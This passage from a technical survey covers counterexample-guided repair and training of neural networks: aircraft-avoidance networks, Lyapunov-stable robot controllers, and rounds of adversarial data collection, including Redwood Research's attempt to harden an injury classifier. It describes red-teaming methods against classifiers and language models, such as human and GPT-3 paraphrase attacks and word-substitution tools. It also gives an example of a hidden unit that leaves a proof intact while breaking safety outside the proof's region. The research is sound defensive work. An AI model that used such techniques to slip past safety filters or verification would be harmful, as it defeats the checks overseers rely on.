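and training tries to keep the second term small. The best solution is θ = −1, which makes the second term equal to 1. But suppose training starts at θ = 0, where x = 0 is a counterexample. Training can correct it without increasing the second term by moving to θ = 1, but then x = 1 is a counterexample. The next repair moves to θ = 2, and so on, further and further from the solution.

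The success of repair also depends on which counterexample the verifier returns. An early-exit verifier returns the first one it finds, while an optimal verifier returns the worst. Suppose a model outputs θ − x, which must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1, and training keeps θ as close to zero as possible. An optimal verifier returns x = 1, and a single repair solves the problem by setting θ to 1. An early-exit verifier could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and continue towards 1/2. Each repair raises θ only as far as the latest counterexample, so θ never passes 1/2.

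It is not known whether the repair loop always ends for ordinary networks with bounded inputs, which include the ACAS Xu networks. The worst point can be anywhere in the region and can move when the weights change, so the argument about corners fails. But bounded inputs also keep the counterexamples from diverging to infinity. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the same loop to networks that choose actions, again without a general guarantee that it ends. There are guarantees for some narrower problems, such as repairing the controllers in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026).

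A suitable repair may also be hard to find, or may not exist. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies whether changing a limited number of weights can make a network satisfy a property. Verification checks one set of weights on all inputs, and repair has to find weights that pass this check. The paper also notes that repair tools search over continuous weights and then round them to values a computer can store, which is a different problem from searching the storable values directly.

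### Early-exit verifiers and faster searches

In Boetius and colleagues' experiments, the theoretical weakness of early-exit verifiers caused no visible problems. They tried to repair all 34 networks that violated the second property, again with a limit of three hours each. They succeeded every time with the early-exit verifier and 28 times with the optimal one. Using the worst counterexample often reduced the number of rounds, but finding it usually took more time than this saved. Median accuracy was about 99.6% with either verifier. Some runs in the wider set of experiments failed because they reached the time limit or could not correct the stored points, but none took an unusually large number of rounds.

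They also tried searching for violations with a fast attack, PGD, and running the verifier only when PGD found no more. They tested this on a digit classifier, repairing its robustness around groups of 25 training images with ε = 0.03. Starting with PGD was fastest in 70% of cases, and using only the early-exit verifier was fastest in 26%. PGD was about ten times faster than the verifier and could find worse violations.

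PGD generally found no counterexamples on the ACAS Xu networks, although they all had some, so adversarial training that used PGD would have had little to train on. SpecRepair's global optimiser did find counterexamples, about ten times faster than the verifier. Using the optimiser saved less time overall than expected, because it sometimes led to more rounds of repair or made the last verification slower.

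For linear models, the result about corners makes the loop unnecessary. Boetius and colleagues tested this on linear regression models that predict where a number appears in a sorted list. They put the constraints for every corner into one optimisation problem and solved it exactly. Under the stricter of two error limits, this repaired 72% of the models, compared with 58% for SpecRepair, which they restricted to two rounds. The exact method finds a repair whenever one exists, so no linear model could have met the limit in the other 28% of cases.

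### Provable repair

When gradient descent fails to correct a network, engineers cannot tell whether a repair is impossible or they chose a poor learning rate. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) avoid this uncertainty by turning the repair of one layer into a linear program. A solver can then find the smallest change to that layer that corrects every listed point, or prove that no change to that layer can correct them all.

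The difficulty is that each weight in a ReLU network both helps determine which units are active and changes what the active units contribute to the output. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by using two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and determines which units are active. The second uses the same active units to calculate the output, and the repair changes only this copy. For any given input, the output is then a linear function of the changes to one layer.

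One of their examples is a small network that outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repair must bring the first output between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. If a, b and c are changes to three numbers in the first layer, the new outputs are

−0.5 − 0.5a and −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

The first requirement means that a must be between 0.6 and 1. The smallest total change that meets both requirements is a = 0.6, b ≈ 1.13 and c = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

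The method can also correct infinitely many points. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and is linear within each one, so correcting the corners of a piece corrects everything inside it. But finding all the pieces is practical only along lines or, for medium-sized networks, on two-dimensional slices, so the method cannot cover the full five-dimensional region of an ACAS Xu property.

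### Provable repair compared with fine-tuning

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared provable repair with fine-tuning on three tasks:

- **Unusual photographs.** An image classifier with nine classes was right on 93.6% of ordinary photographs but only 18.6% of a set of 752 that image classifiers often get wrong. The repair had to correct all 752.
- **Foggy digits.** A digit classifier was right on 96.5% of clean images and about 20% of foggy ones. The repair had to correct every image on 100 lines, each running from a clean digit to a foggy version of it.
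- **Aircraft.** One ACAS Xu network violated the eighth property, which allows only clear of conflict or weak left in certain encounters. The repair covered ten two-dimensional slices of the region.

Fine-tuning used a finite sample of points from the lines and slices. In the table, generalisation is the gain in accuracy on similar inputs outside the repair set. Generalisation and drawdown are both in percentage points:

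| Task and method | Generalisation | Drawdown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, provable repair | Not tested | 5.3 | 8 min |
| Photographs, fine-tuning, batches of 2 | Not tested | 15.4 | 1 h 22 min |
| Photographs, fine-tuning, batches of 16 | Not tested | 13.4 | 2 h 33 min |
| Digits, provable repair of layer 2 | 42.9 | 2.4 | 11 min |
| Digits, provable repair of layer 3 | 46.0 | 5.9 | 18 s |
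| Digits, fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 3 s |
| Digits, fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 60.0 | 3.2 | 2 s |
| Aircraft, provable repair | 94.7 | 0 | 21 s |
| Aircraft, fine-tuning | 96.0 | 11.9 | Stopped after 1 h 18 min |

Provable repair corrected every error in the repair set on all three tasks. Fine-tuning also corrected all 752 photographs and the sampled digits, but on the aircraft task it increased the number of wrong sampled points in the repair set from 3 to 181. It also introduced errors on 650 of 5,466 other points that the original network had handled correctly, while provable repair introduced none.

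The digit results are more favourable to fine-tuning than Sotoudeh and Thakur's summary suggests. At the lower learning rate, fine-tuning took two seconds and raised accuracy on new foggy images to about 80%, compared with about 65% for the better provable repair. Its drawdown was between those of the two provable repairs. But the result depended heavily on the learning rate. With 50 lines instead of 100, fine-tuning at the higher rate left the network's accuracy little better than chance.

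The comparison also favors provable repair in some ways. Fine-tuning did not use the original training data, which engineers usually mix in to limit drawdown. For the photographs, the table gives provable repair's result for the layer with the least drawdown, and an engineer would have to try several layers to find it. With all 752 photographs, the solver found repairs in seven of the ten layers, proved that two had none, and ran out of time on the remaining one.

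Sotoudeh and Thakur also tested a more cautious kind of fine-tuning, which changed one layer, penalised large changes and stopped when accuracy on held-out repair points began to fall. On the photographs, it caused almost no drawdown but left at least 72% of the repair set wrong. On the aircraft task, applying it to either of the last two layers corrected all 5,466 counterexamples outside the repair set, with a drawdown below one point, but left some of the sampled repair points wrong. Fixing the listed failures doesn't guarantee that similar ones are fixed, or the reverse.

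### How well repairs generalise now

The broadest recent comparison is by You, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*. They tested 16 methods on five image classifiers, keeping the images used for repair separate from those used for testing. Their repair rate is the share of the original network's errors on test images that the new network gets right. They also measured the share of all test images that the repair broke. The averages differed according to which part of the network a method changed:

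| Part changed | Repair rate | Relative change in accuracy | Newly broken images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Particular layers | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Particular neurons | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

Most repairs generalised poorly. In only 11 of 63 cases did a method correct more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy, and in 10 of those the method changed the whole network.

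The methods that corrected the most errors also tended to break the most images. One of them, Editable Training, corrected 36.49% of errors but broke 12.39% of test images. For a network that starts with 65.5% accuracy, like one of those in the study, 36.49% of the errors is about 12.6% of all images, so overall accuracy would barely change and would not show the damage.

Repairs also affected robustness and fairness. HUDD, which retrains the network on images similar to representative failures, was among the best methods for accuracy but made networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Another method, which makes small changes to particular layers, increased a measure of unequal treatment between racial groups by 44% on a dataset of faces.

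Results were generally worse on larger networks. One method corrected over 70% of a small digit classifier's errors, but it reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. The study by You and colleagues did not include SpecRepair or Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, so it does not show how well those methods would generalise under the same conditions.

Some newer methods give up proofs to handle more kinds of network and fault. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, note that repair methods with formal guarantees often struggle with larger networks. Their method estimates which neurons contribute most to a fault, then searches for better weights for them. They report that correcting hidden triggers, adversarial errors or unfair predictions typically reduces accuracy by less than 2%.

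### Why a proof stops at the edge of its region

A proof of the second ACAS Xu property covers only intruders at least 55,947.691 feet away. An engineer could add one ReLU unit to a repaired network that changes the clear-of-conflict score by

−max(0, 55,947 − ρ)

This term is zero everywhere in the region, so the network's outputs there don't change and the proof still holds. But at 1,000 feet the term lowers the score by 54,947, so the network would advise "clear of conflict" no matter how the intruder was moving. Two other properties would expose the fault for certain intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, but none of the four properties that researchers check on all 45 networks covers a distance of 1,000 feet.

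Retraining is unlikely to produce such an extreme fault, but it changes weights that affect the entire input space, and the proof does not limit the effects outside the region it covers. When Bauer-Marquart and colleagues repaired a digit classifier's robustness around one image at a time, all 100 repairs succeeded, but median accuracy on test images fell from 97.8% to 96.0%, and in the worst case to 69.3%. Each proof covered only the perturbation set of one image. Boetius and colleagues later used groups of 25 images, which they described as still too small to be useful in practice.

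Repairing each region separately limits this side effect but does not extend the proof beyond those regions. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses different patches for different regions. According to the paper, an adversarial example outside all the known regions may get the wrong patch.

Engineers can check ACAS Xu networks over the whole input space, because the original tables define the correct advice everywhere. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a hybrid system that divides the space into boxes along the table's grid. In each box, a verifier checks whether all the advice the network could give is consistent with the table. Image classifiers have no such table, so engineers cannot check them this way.

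## Robot controllers: both methods applied to the same stability condition

The ACAS Xu studies compared ways of repairing a finished network. Work on robot controllers allows a closer comparison of the two training methods, because one team trained the same kind of controller with each method and used one exact verifier for both.

### The stability condition

Take an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor at its base has to balance upright. Its state x consists of two numbers, the rod's angle and how fast the angle is changing. In the target state x*, the rod is upright and still. At each time step a controller network π reads the state and chooses a torque, and the physics f determines the next state:

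xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ))

Simulations from many starting states can't prove that the rod always ends up at x*. For a proof, engineers train a second network, the Lyapunov function V, which gives every state a number, a little like the energy that the controller still has to remove. Two conditions must hold throughout a chosen region:

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state x

V(xₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(xₜ)

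The constant κ is the fraction by which V must shrink at each step. If κ is 0.01, V falls below 1% of its starting value within 500 steps. V keeps shrinking towards zero, and it is zero only at x*, so the state must approach x*.

This argument needs the second condition at every step, and a single state that violates it can stop the system permanently. *PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a one-number state and V(x) = x² + sin²(πx). This function is positive everywhere except at zero, but it has a dip near x = 0.90, where V is about 0.91. Between the dip and zero, V rises to about 1.28. A controller that has learned to move downhill on V can bring the system to rest in the dip and stay there. Every starting state that leads into the dip fails too, even though V falls all the way there. States very close to the dip also violate the condition, since V barely falls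 there, but random sampling can easily miss such a small region.

If the region contains no violations, the proof covers the states with V(x) below some level ρ, provided they all lie inside the region. V can only fall, so a system that starts among these states stays among them. They form a guaranteed part of the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the system ends at x*. The proof does not cover the other states in the region, because the system may leave the region from some of them on the next step.

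### Two trainers, one verifier

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, train the controller and the Lyapunov function together. A third network, trained beforehand, approximates the physics. All three use leaky ReLU units, which are linear on either side of zero. Once each unit's side is fixed, the violation of a stability condition is a linear function of the state. The verifier can therefore find the worst violation anywhere in a box of states by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. It solves one program for each condition.

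One way to use the results is to store them:

1. Run the verifier on the current networks. If it finds no violation, stop, because the conditions hold throughout the box.
2. Add the worst state for each condition to a training set, along with any other counterexamples the solver came across.
3. Run gradient descent on the average violation over the stored states until it reaches zero or the training hits a time limit. Return to step 1.

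The other trainer stores nothing:

1. Run the same verifier, and stop if it finds no violation.
2. Compute the gradient of the two worst violations with respect to the weights.
3. Take one step that lowers their sum, discard the states and return to step 1.

The stored-set trainer is repeated fine-tuning on counterexamples, except that the first round starts from arbitrary weights. The worst-case trainer is adversarial training with an exact search instead of PGD. It relies on the gradient of a maximum, which Danskin's theorem describes.

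Dai and colleagues ran both trainers on all three of their systems: the pendulum, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves only in a vertical plane, and a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions. The times are averages for fairly small boxes:

| System | Numbers in the state | Stored-set trainer | Worst-case trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 seconds | 224 seconds |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 948 seconds | 1,005 seconds |
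| 3D quadrotor | 12 | No solution after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

On the pendulum, the stored-set trainer was about 27 times faster. A likely reason is that it can take many gradient steps between calls to the verifier, while the worst-case trainer has to call the verifier before every step.

The near-tie on the 2D quadrotor makes the stored-set trainer look faster than it was, because its average leaves out two runs that had not finished after six hours. If those were two of the ten runs that the team planned, counting each as six hours would raise the average to about 5,100 seconds. The loss also fluctuated wildly under the stored-set trainer, while it fell steadily under the other.

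Dai and colleagues suspect that training on a stored set overfits, correcting violations at the stored states while causing large ones elsewhere. A few stored states can represent the pendulum's possible states well, but systems whose states contain more numbers need far more points, as an image's perturbation set does. Trying ten values for each number gives 100 combinations for the pendulum's two numbers, a million for the 2D quadrotor's six and a trillion for the 3D quadrotor's twelve.

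The evidence for this explanation is limited, because the larger systems also had larger networks and the 3D result comes from only three runs. The team called the comparison "not yet conclusive" and was still trying to improve the stored-set trainer on large systems.

The resulting controllers worked well in simulation. The 2D quadrotor's network reached a steady hover from 9,996 of 10,000 random starting states, compared with 8,078 for a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller. The four failures don't contradict the proof, because the starting states came from a larger box than the one the proof covers.

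The proof also applies only to the network that approximates the physics. This approximation was less accurate for the 3D quadrotor, and V sometimes rose when the team simulated the drone with the original equations. The drone still reached a hover every time.

### Cheap searches and a final proof

The exact verifier limits the size of the networks. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the number of units, and the largest controller in the 2021 experiments had hidden layers of only 16 and 8 units. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore took the verifier out of training:

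1. Start from random states in the box and use PGD to increase the violation.
2. Add the resulting states to a growing set.
3. Train on the whole set for several epochs, then return to step 1.
4. After training, run the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove the conditions.

This method combines the two earlier trainers. PGD keeps searching for counterexamples to the current networks, as in adversarial training, but those it finds stay in the training set. A weak search can waste training time, but it cannot produce a false guarantee, because the verifier still has to check the result.

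PGD alone was not enough for the 2D quadrotor. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box, including at states from which the controller may be unable to recover, such as a drone near the edge that is moving outwards fast. With that requirement, PGD kept finding counterexamples throughout training. Yang and colleagues relaxed it, so that every state x in the box has to meet one of two requirements:

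V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by the required share and the next state is still in the box

Training now ignores states outside the part of the box the proof will cover. The team could then train and verify a controller for the 2D quadrotor. More counterexamples would not have solved the original problem if no controller could meet the condition throughout the box.

The new condition can also guarantee stability over a larger region. In one of the paper's examples, the state consists of two numbers, each between −1 and 1, and both shrink by 10% at every step. With V(x) = x₁² + x₂², the new condition guarantees stability over the whole square, while the older approach guarantees it only in the largest circle that fits inside, which covers 79% of the square's area.

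If the final check fails, the verifier can repeat it with a lower ρ. For instance, a remaining counterexample with V = 0.8 rules out any ρ above 0.8, but the verifier may still be able to prove a smaller region safe.

Verification took 33 seconds for the pendulum, 1.1 hours for the 2D quadrotor, and 8.9 hours for a version of the quadrotor that senses its surroundings with six lidar beams and has to estimate its own state. If every round of training needed a 1.1-hour check, verification alone would take more than four days over 100 rounds.

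### Verifier counterexamples in current training

In 2026, PGD with a stored set of counterexamples is still a common way to train these controllers. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses it instead of slower verifiers, and ends the first stage of training when the violation rate is below 1% and the set has not grown for 100 iterations. This stopping rule is practical, but meeting it does not prove that the controller satisfies the stability condition.

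Other methods train on the verifier's counterexamples. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, search for violations with PGD, sometimes together with a particle swarm, in which many candidate states move towards the worst violations found so far. The swarm doesn't use gradients, so it can still work where PGD's gradients vanish. When these searches find nothing, a verifier checks the region, and any violation it finds goes into the training set. The method succeeded on two systems whose states each consist of three numbers.

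Hu and colleagues analyse a small ball around x* separately, because their verifier cannot handle states very close to x*, where V is almost zero. They estimate one of the bounds in that analysis by sampling, which leaves a small gap in the proof.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, run PGD every 10 epochs and an exact verifier after every 500. They restart the set of PGD counterexamples in each round but keep the verifier's counterexamples for all later rounds. They also tested whether a better design for V reduces the need for counterexamples. Their PLNet design is positive away from x* whatever its weights are, and it limits how steeply V can rise. These are the averages for the pendulum over five runs:

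| Lyapunov function | Verifier rounds | Total time | Guaranteed area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.4 | 243 seconds | 40 |
| PLNet | 1.0 | 259 seconds | 132 |
| Quadratic formula | 1.0 | 159 seconds | 60 |

PLNet passed the first check in every run, and its guaranteed area was more than three times as large as the ordinary network's. It saved no time overall because it was slower to train. On a second task, steering a vehicle along a circular path, the simple quadratic formula guaranteed the largest area after the verifier extended the checked region beyond the training region.

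Zhong and colleagues also change the design of V. They argue that adding counterexamples to the training set makes false dips less of a problem but does not rule them out. Their network can have only one minimum, at x*, so the dip at 0.90 in their example could not occur.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) first trains the controller to copy an LQR controller, because training from random weights often fails for systems with many state variables. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do the same.

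### A faster exact verifier

Stability is now a standard test for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes a benchmark based on a 2D quadrotor controller, in which a small ReLU network again approximates the physics.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster exact verifier throughout training. It divides the state space into regions where V is linear and checks many of them in parallel. To prove that V is positive in a region, it only needs to check the corners, as in provable repair. The slope of V is constant within a region, which also makes it easier to prove that V falls. Hyperlyve uses the original equations of motion and returns a counterexample from every region that has one. Training then adds these counterexamples to the stored set.

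The team compared Hyperlyve with α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the top two verifiers in the 2026 competition. They used Lyapunov functions from early and late in training, for a robot arm with two joints and for the Lorenz system, a standard test case with three state variables. The table gives the number of seconds to the first counterexample, then Hyperlyve's results for the full check:

| Lyapunov function | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve | Hyperlyve, full check |
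|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz, early | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 221 counterexamples in 11.8 s |
| Lorenz, late | 47.3 | 8.8 | 2.7 | 1 in 11.8 s |
| Robot arm, early | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 545 in 136.2 s |
| Robot arm, late | 3,159.7 | Over 3,600 | 13.2 | 1 in 124.9 s |

Early in training, violations are common and all three tools find one almost immediately. Late in training, the robot arm had only one violating region left, and α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes to find a counterexample there. α,β-CROWN runs PGD before its slower exact search, so PGD probably missed it. Exact search seems most useful near the end of training, when faster searches stop finding counterexamples.

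Yarbrough and colleagues argue that the hundreds of extra counterexamples early on also improve training, but they did not test this separately. The whole process, including training, took 53 minutes for the robot arm and 77 seconds for an epidemic model with ten state variables.

So faster verifiers have made it practical to train on exact counterexamples again, at least for some systems of this size. But Hyperlyve trains only the Lyapunov function, for a finished controller. If that controller can leave the robot stuck away from x*, no valid Lyapunov function exists for the region, and the controller needs more training.

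## Failures found by people and simulators

In the image, aircraft and robot studies, a formula defined the inputs to search, such as every image within ε of a photograph. No formula covers every way to insult someone, or every sentence that follows from a paragraph. Changing one word can also change the correct answer, so a program cannot alter text freely and keep the old label. For tasks like these, people write the counterexamples and other people check the labels. For images, a simulator can sometimes produce both the counterexample and its label, because the contents of each scene it draws are already on record.

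People are too slow to search for failures before every training update, so researchers collect them in rounds and train on the stored set. Where a program can judge the result, as in Go, researchers can instead retrain a machine attacker for each round. The experiments below date from 2018 to 2022 and used much weaker models than today's, so their accuracy figures are out of date and the differences between methods may have changed too.

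### Twenty rounds against a retrained model

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text implies another. They chose ten paragraphs from old books and paid workers to write sentences that did or did not follow from a paragraph. One worker wrote that the physicist Michael Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts. The sentence followed from the paragraph, but the model got it wrong.

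The team collected 11,000 sentences in each of three ways. For the ordinary data, workers saw no model. For the fixed-model data, they earned a bonus whenever a sentence fooled a model that never changed. For the retrained-model data, they earned the same bonus, but after each of 20 rounds the team fine-tuned the model on everything collected so far. Other workers then labelled every sentence independently, and the team dropped sentences that these workers disagreed on. The team kept sentences that had failed to fool the model, so neither adversarial set consisted only of counterexamples.

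A test made of sentences written to fool a model would have favoured the adversarial data. The team therefore wrote 680 test sentences without a model and asked five other researchers to write 320 more. It then dropped 21 sentences that fewer than 10 of 15 workers had judged correctly. Individual workers judged the remaining sentences correctly 93.2% of the time.

After four rounds, models trained on ordinary data had the highest accuracy, but their progress soon levelled off. By round 20, models trained on the retrained-model data made 26% fewer errors than those trained on ordinary data, and did significantly better than those trained on the fixed-model data. The best model reached 84.4% accuracy after training on about 700 sentences per paragraph, still well below human accuracy.

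One possible reason is that the retrained model became harder to fool, so workers had to find new kinds of mistake. The sentences these workers wrote became more complex from round to round, while the other two groups' sentences did not. The fixed model was about as easy to fool at the end as at the beginning, so workers could keep using the same tricks.

| Measure | Ordinary | Fixed model | Retrained model |
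|---|---|---|---|
| Different words used | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other sentence | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy when guessing without the paragraph | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

The team cut the three sets to the same size before measuring them. The last row comes from a model that was given only the sentence, so a high score means that the answer could often be predicted from the wording alone. The retrained-model sentences were the most varied, but they were also longer and more complex, so we can't tell from this study how much of the gain came from variety alone.

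Each of these sentences cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value, because extra ordinary sentences eventually added little. The data also helped a newer model, ALBERT, but by less. ALBERT scored 85.8% after training on the retrained-model data and 83.1% after training on ordinary data, which is about 16% fewer errors.

Twenty rounds improved the model's judgement of new sentences about the same ten paragraphs. But on two standard tests using other texts, training on any of the three kinds of data left accuracy close to that of the starting model.

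### Results after one round

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested a single round on a different task, in which a model has to find the answer to a question in a short Wikipedia passage. They randomly assigned workers to write questions either with no model or with a bonus for fooling one. They matched the number of questions per passage across the training sets, so the sets differed only in how workers had written and selected the questions.

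The table shows how often RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, gave exactly the right answer after training on about 11,300 questions of each kind. The adversarial test came from an earlier project in which people tried to fool RoBERTa. SQuAD and NewsQA are ordinary question sets, while DROP requires more reasoning with numbers and was also collected adversarially.

| Training questions | Adversarial test | SQuAD | NewsQA | DROP |
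|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 21.9% | 60.0% | 33.8% | 34.1% |
| Random sample from workers trying to fool BERT | 21.3% | 65.4% | 39.5% | 38.1% |
| Ordinary | 12.8% | 66.4% | 44.0% | 24.4% |

Training on adversarial questions usually improved results on adversarial tests and worsened them elsewhere. BERT, an older model, did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions instead of adversarial ones, with gains of more than 10 points on six of them.

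Part of the harm came from keeping only the successful attacks. Models trained on a random sample of the adversarial workers' questions did almost as well on SQuAD as models trained on ordinary questions, while models trained on the questions that had fooled BERT did 6.4 points worse. The selection changed the mix of questions. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions, 148 ordinary questions started with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers learned to ask about something else. Training only on the successful attacks therefore gives a model too few questions about dates.

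Adding 23,100 questions from the original training set reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. The adversarial data then matched ordinary data on more of the outside datasets. But on SearchQA, a set of quiz questions, adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered BERT's score from 11.3% to 8.7%, while adding ordinary ones raised it to 13.6%.

These results conflict less with those of Wallace and colleagues than they first appear to. Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions per passage, whereas Wallace and colleagues had hundreds of sentences per paragraph and also found ordinary data better at first. Retraining the model explains only part of the difference, because data collected against a fixed model, in effect one very long round, also beat ordinary data by the end. The tests also differed, since Wallace and colleagues found their gain on familiar paragraphs.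 Neither study found a general gain on outside datasets.

### Three rounds with the old failures kept

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected three rounds of language-inference data on a much larger scale, with about 163,000 training examples. Workers could keep trying until they fooled the model or ran out of attempts. After each round, the team trained a new model on the original data and all the adversarial data so far. The table shows BERT's accuracy on each round's test set, where guessing among the three possible answers would score 33%:

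| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

BERT's score of zero on the first test is by design, because that test contains only sentences that fooled this version of BERT. After training on the first round, BERT scored about as well as guessing would on the later tests. Those tests were especially hard because workers had written them to fool RoBERTa, a stronger model. Adding the later rounds to the training data did not undo BERT's gains on the first test.

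This training lowered BERT's scores on ordinary tests by about one point or less and didn't lower RoBERTa's. Nie and colleagues also replaced about a sixth of the ordinary data with the same amount of adversarial data. RoBERTa's accuracy on the round 1 development set rose from 48.0% to 73.3%, while its accuracy on ordinary data stayed the same. Adversarial data therefore seems much safer when most of the training set is ordinary, as the mixed-data results of Kaushik and colleagues also suggest.

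Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, repaired a classifier for offensive messages in the same way. In each of three rounds, they collected 1,000 offensive messages that the classifier had marked as safe. They then trained a new classifier on the original data and the messages from all rounds so far. Workers could score up to five points by fooling the classifier, with two tries for each point. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

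The team also trained a classifier on 3,000 ordinary offensive messages, which workers had written without trying to fool a model. They measured both classifiers with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a classifier catches most offensive messages and raises few false alarms. On the adversarial messages, the final repaired classifier scored 67.6 and the one trained on ordinary messages scored 41.8. On the original test of Wikipedia comments, the repair lowered the score from 83.3 to 78.0, while training on the ordinary messages lowered it only to 82.1.

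Keeping the old messages did not prevent every new error. The messages collected in the third round had all fooled the second repaired classifier, but the first repaired classifier scored 32.1 on them, so it must have caught some of them even though the second had trained on all the same data and more. Dinan and colleagues did not train a classifier without the earlier rounds, so their results do not show how many more errors would have returned without the old messages.

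In a fourth round, workers wrote replies within a conversation, and their average score against the third repaired classifier rose again, to 2.89. After someone mentioned working at a gas station, one worker replied by talking about following a dream not to work in one, which is offensive only in context. Training on three rounds of isolated messages had done little to help the classifier detect insults that depend on context.

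### A classifier that should never miss an injury

Ziegler and colleagues aimed for much greater reliability. They wanted to practice for situations in which a single failure of an AI system could be catastrophic. In their project, an injury to a fictional character stood in for the catastrophe. A language model proposed the next sentence of a story, and a classifier rejected the sentence if it seemed to introduce an injury.

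Much of the system's reliability came from a very strict threshold. The classifier rejected any sentence with an injury score above about 0.2%, which ruled out more than half of the proposed sentences. This hardly affected quality, since people preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time.

In a random test of 100,033 story extracts, the classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries before any adversarial rounds and two after all three. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that ran the project, estimated that 0.003% of sentences filtered by the original classifier would contain an injury, compared with 0.002% for the final version, with large margins of error. Failures were too rare for random testing to show whether the extra training had helped.

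Random testing was also expensive. At a failure rate of 0.003%, finding one failure would mean labelling about 30,000 sentences and cost roughly $10,000. People who tried to fool the original classifier needed only 20 minutes per failure. With special tools, they needed 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8.

The three rounds used different attacks:

1. Contractors wrote stories by hand and saw the classifier's score for each one. This added 1,492 training examples.
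2. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, paraphrased these stories, and the team kept versions that the classifier still accepted. This added 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with an editing tool. It highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. This added 4,904 examples.

After the model was trained on all three sets, contractors needed 26 minutes to find each failure with the tool and 44 minutes without it, roughly twice as long as before. The 44-minute estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 31 to 67 minutes). One person could still find several failures in a working day, so this is a small improvement for a system that should never fail.

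Most of the examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so the remaining failures were mostly old ones nobody had found rather than new ones caused by the training. In the two-weight classifier, by contrast, too much training on one point created a new counterexample.

The failures that contractors found also seemed milder after training. In a sample of ten that fooled the final classifier, the worst only implied that a character's father had died. But members of the research team used the same tool with different tactics and found failures that described injuries directly, so the contractors' sample was milder partly because of how they searched.

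Redwood Research later added a note to its first report, saying the tone had been too positive for "somewhat weak results". In the discussion below the report, a team member said 4,900 tool-assisted examples were not many for a classifier with 304 million weights, and expected larger models to learn more from each example. The examples may also have lacked variety. The largest set consisted of paraphrases of the first set. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, so contractors could reuse a successful trick for much longer than the workers who faced Wallace and colleagues' retrained model.

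### Cars in a simulator

With a simulator, people don't have to write and label each failure. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* tested this on a network that draws boxes around cars in road scenes. The team built an image generator with 14 settings, including the background, the number and positions of the cars, and the brightness. The generator places each car, so the correct boxes are already known. With random settings, finding a failure took about 30 seconds.

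The researchers trained the detector on 1,500 generated images. On ordinary test images, 98.5% of its boxes were correct (its precision) and it found 98.4% of the cars (its recall). An image counted as a counterexample if the detector's precision or recall on it fell below 75%.

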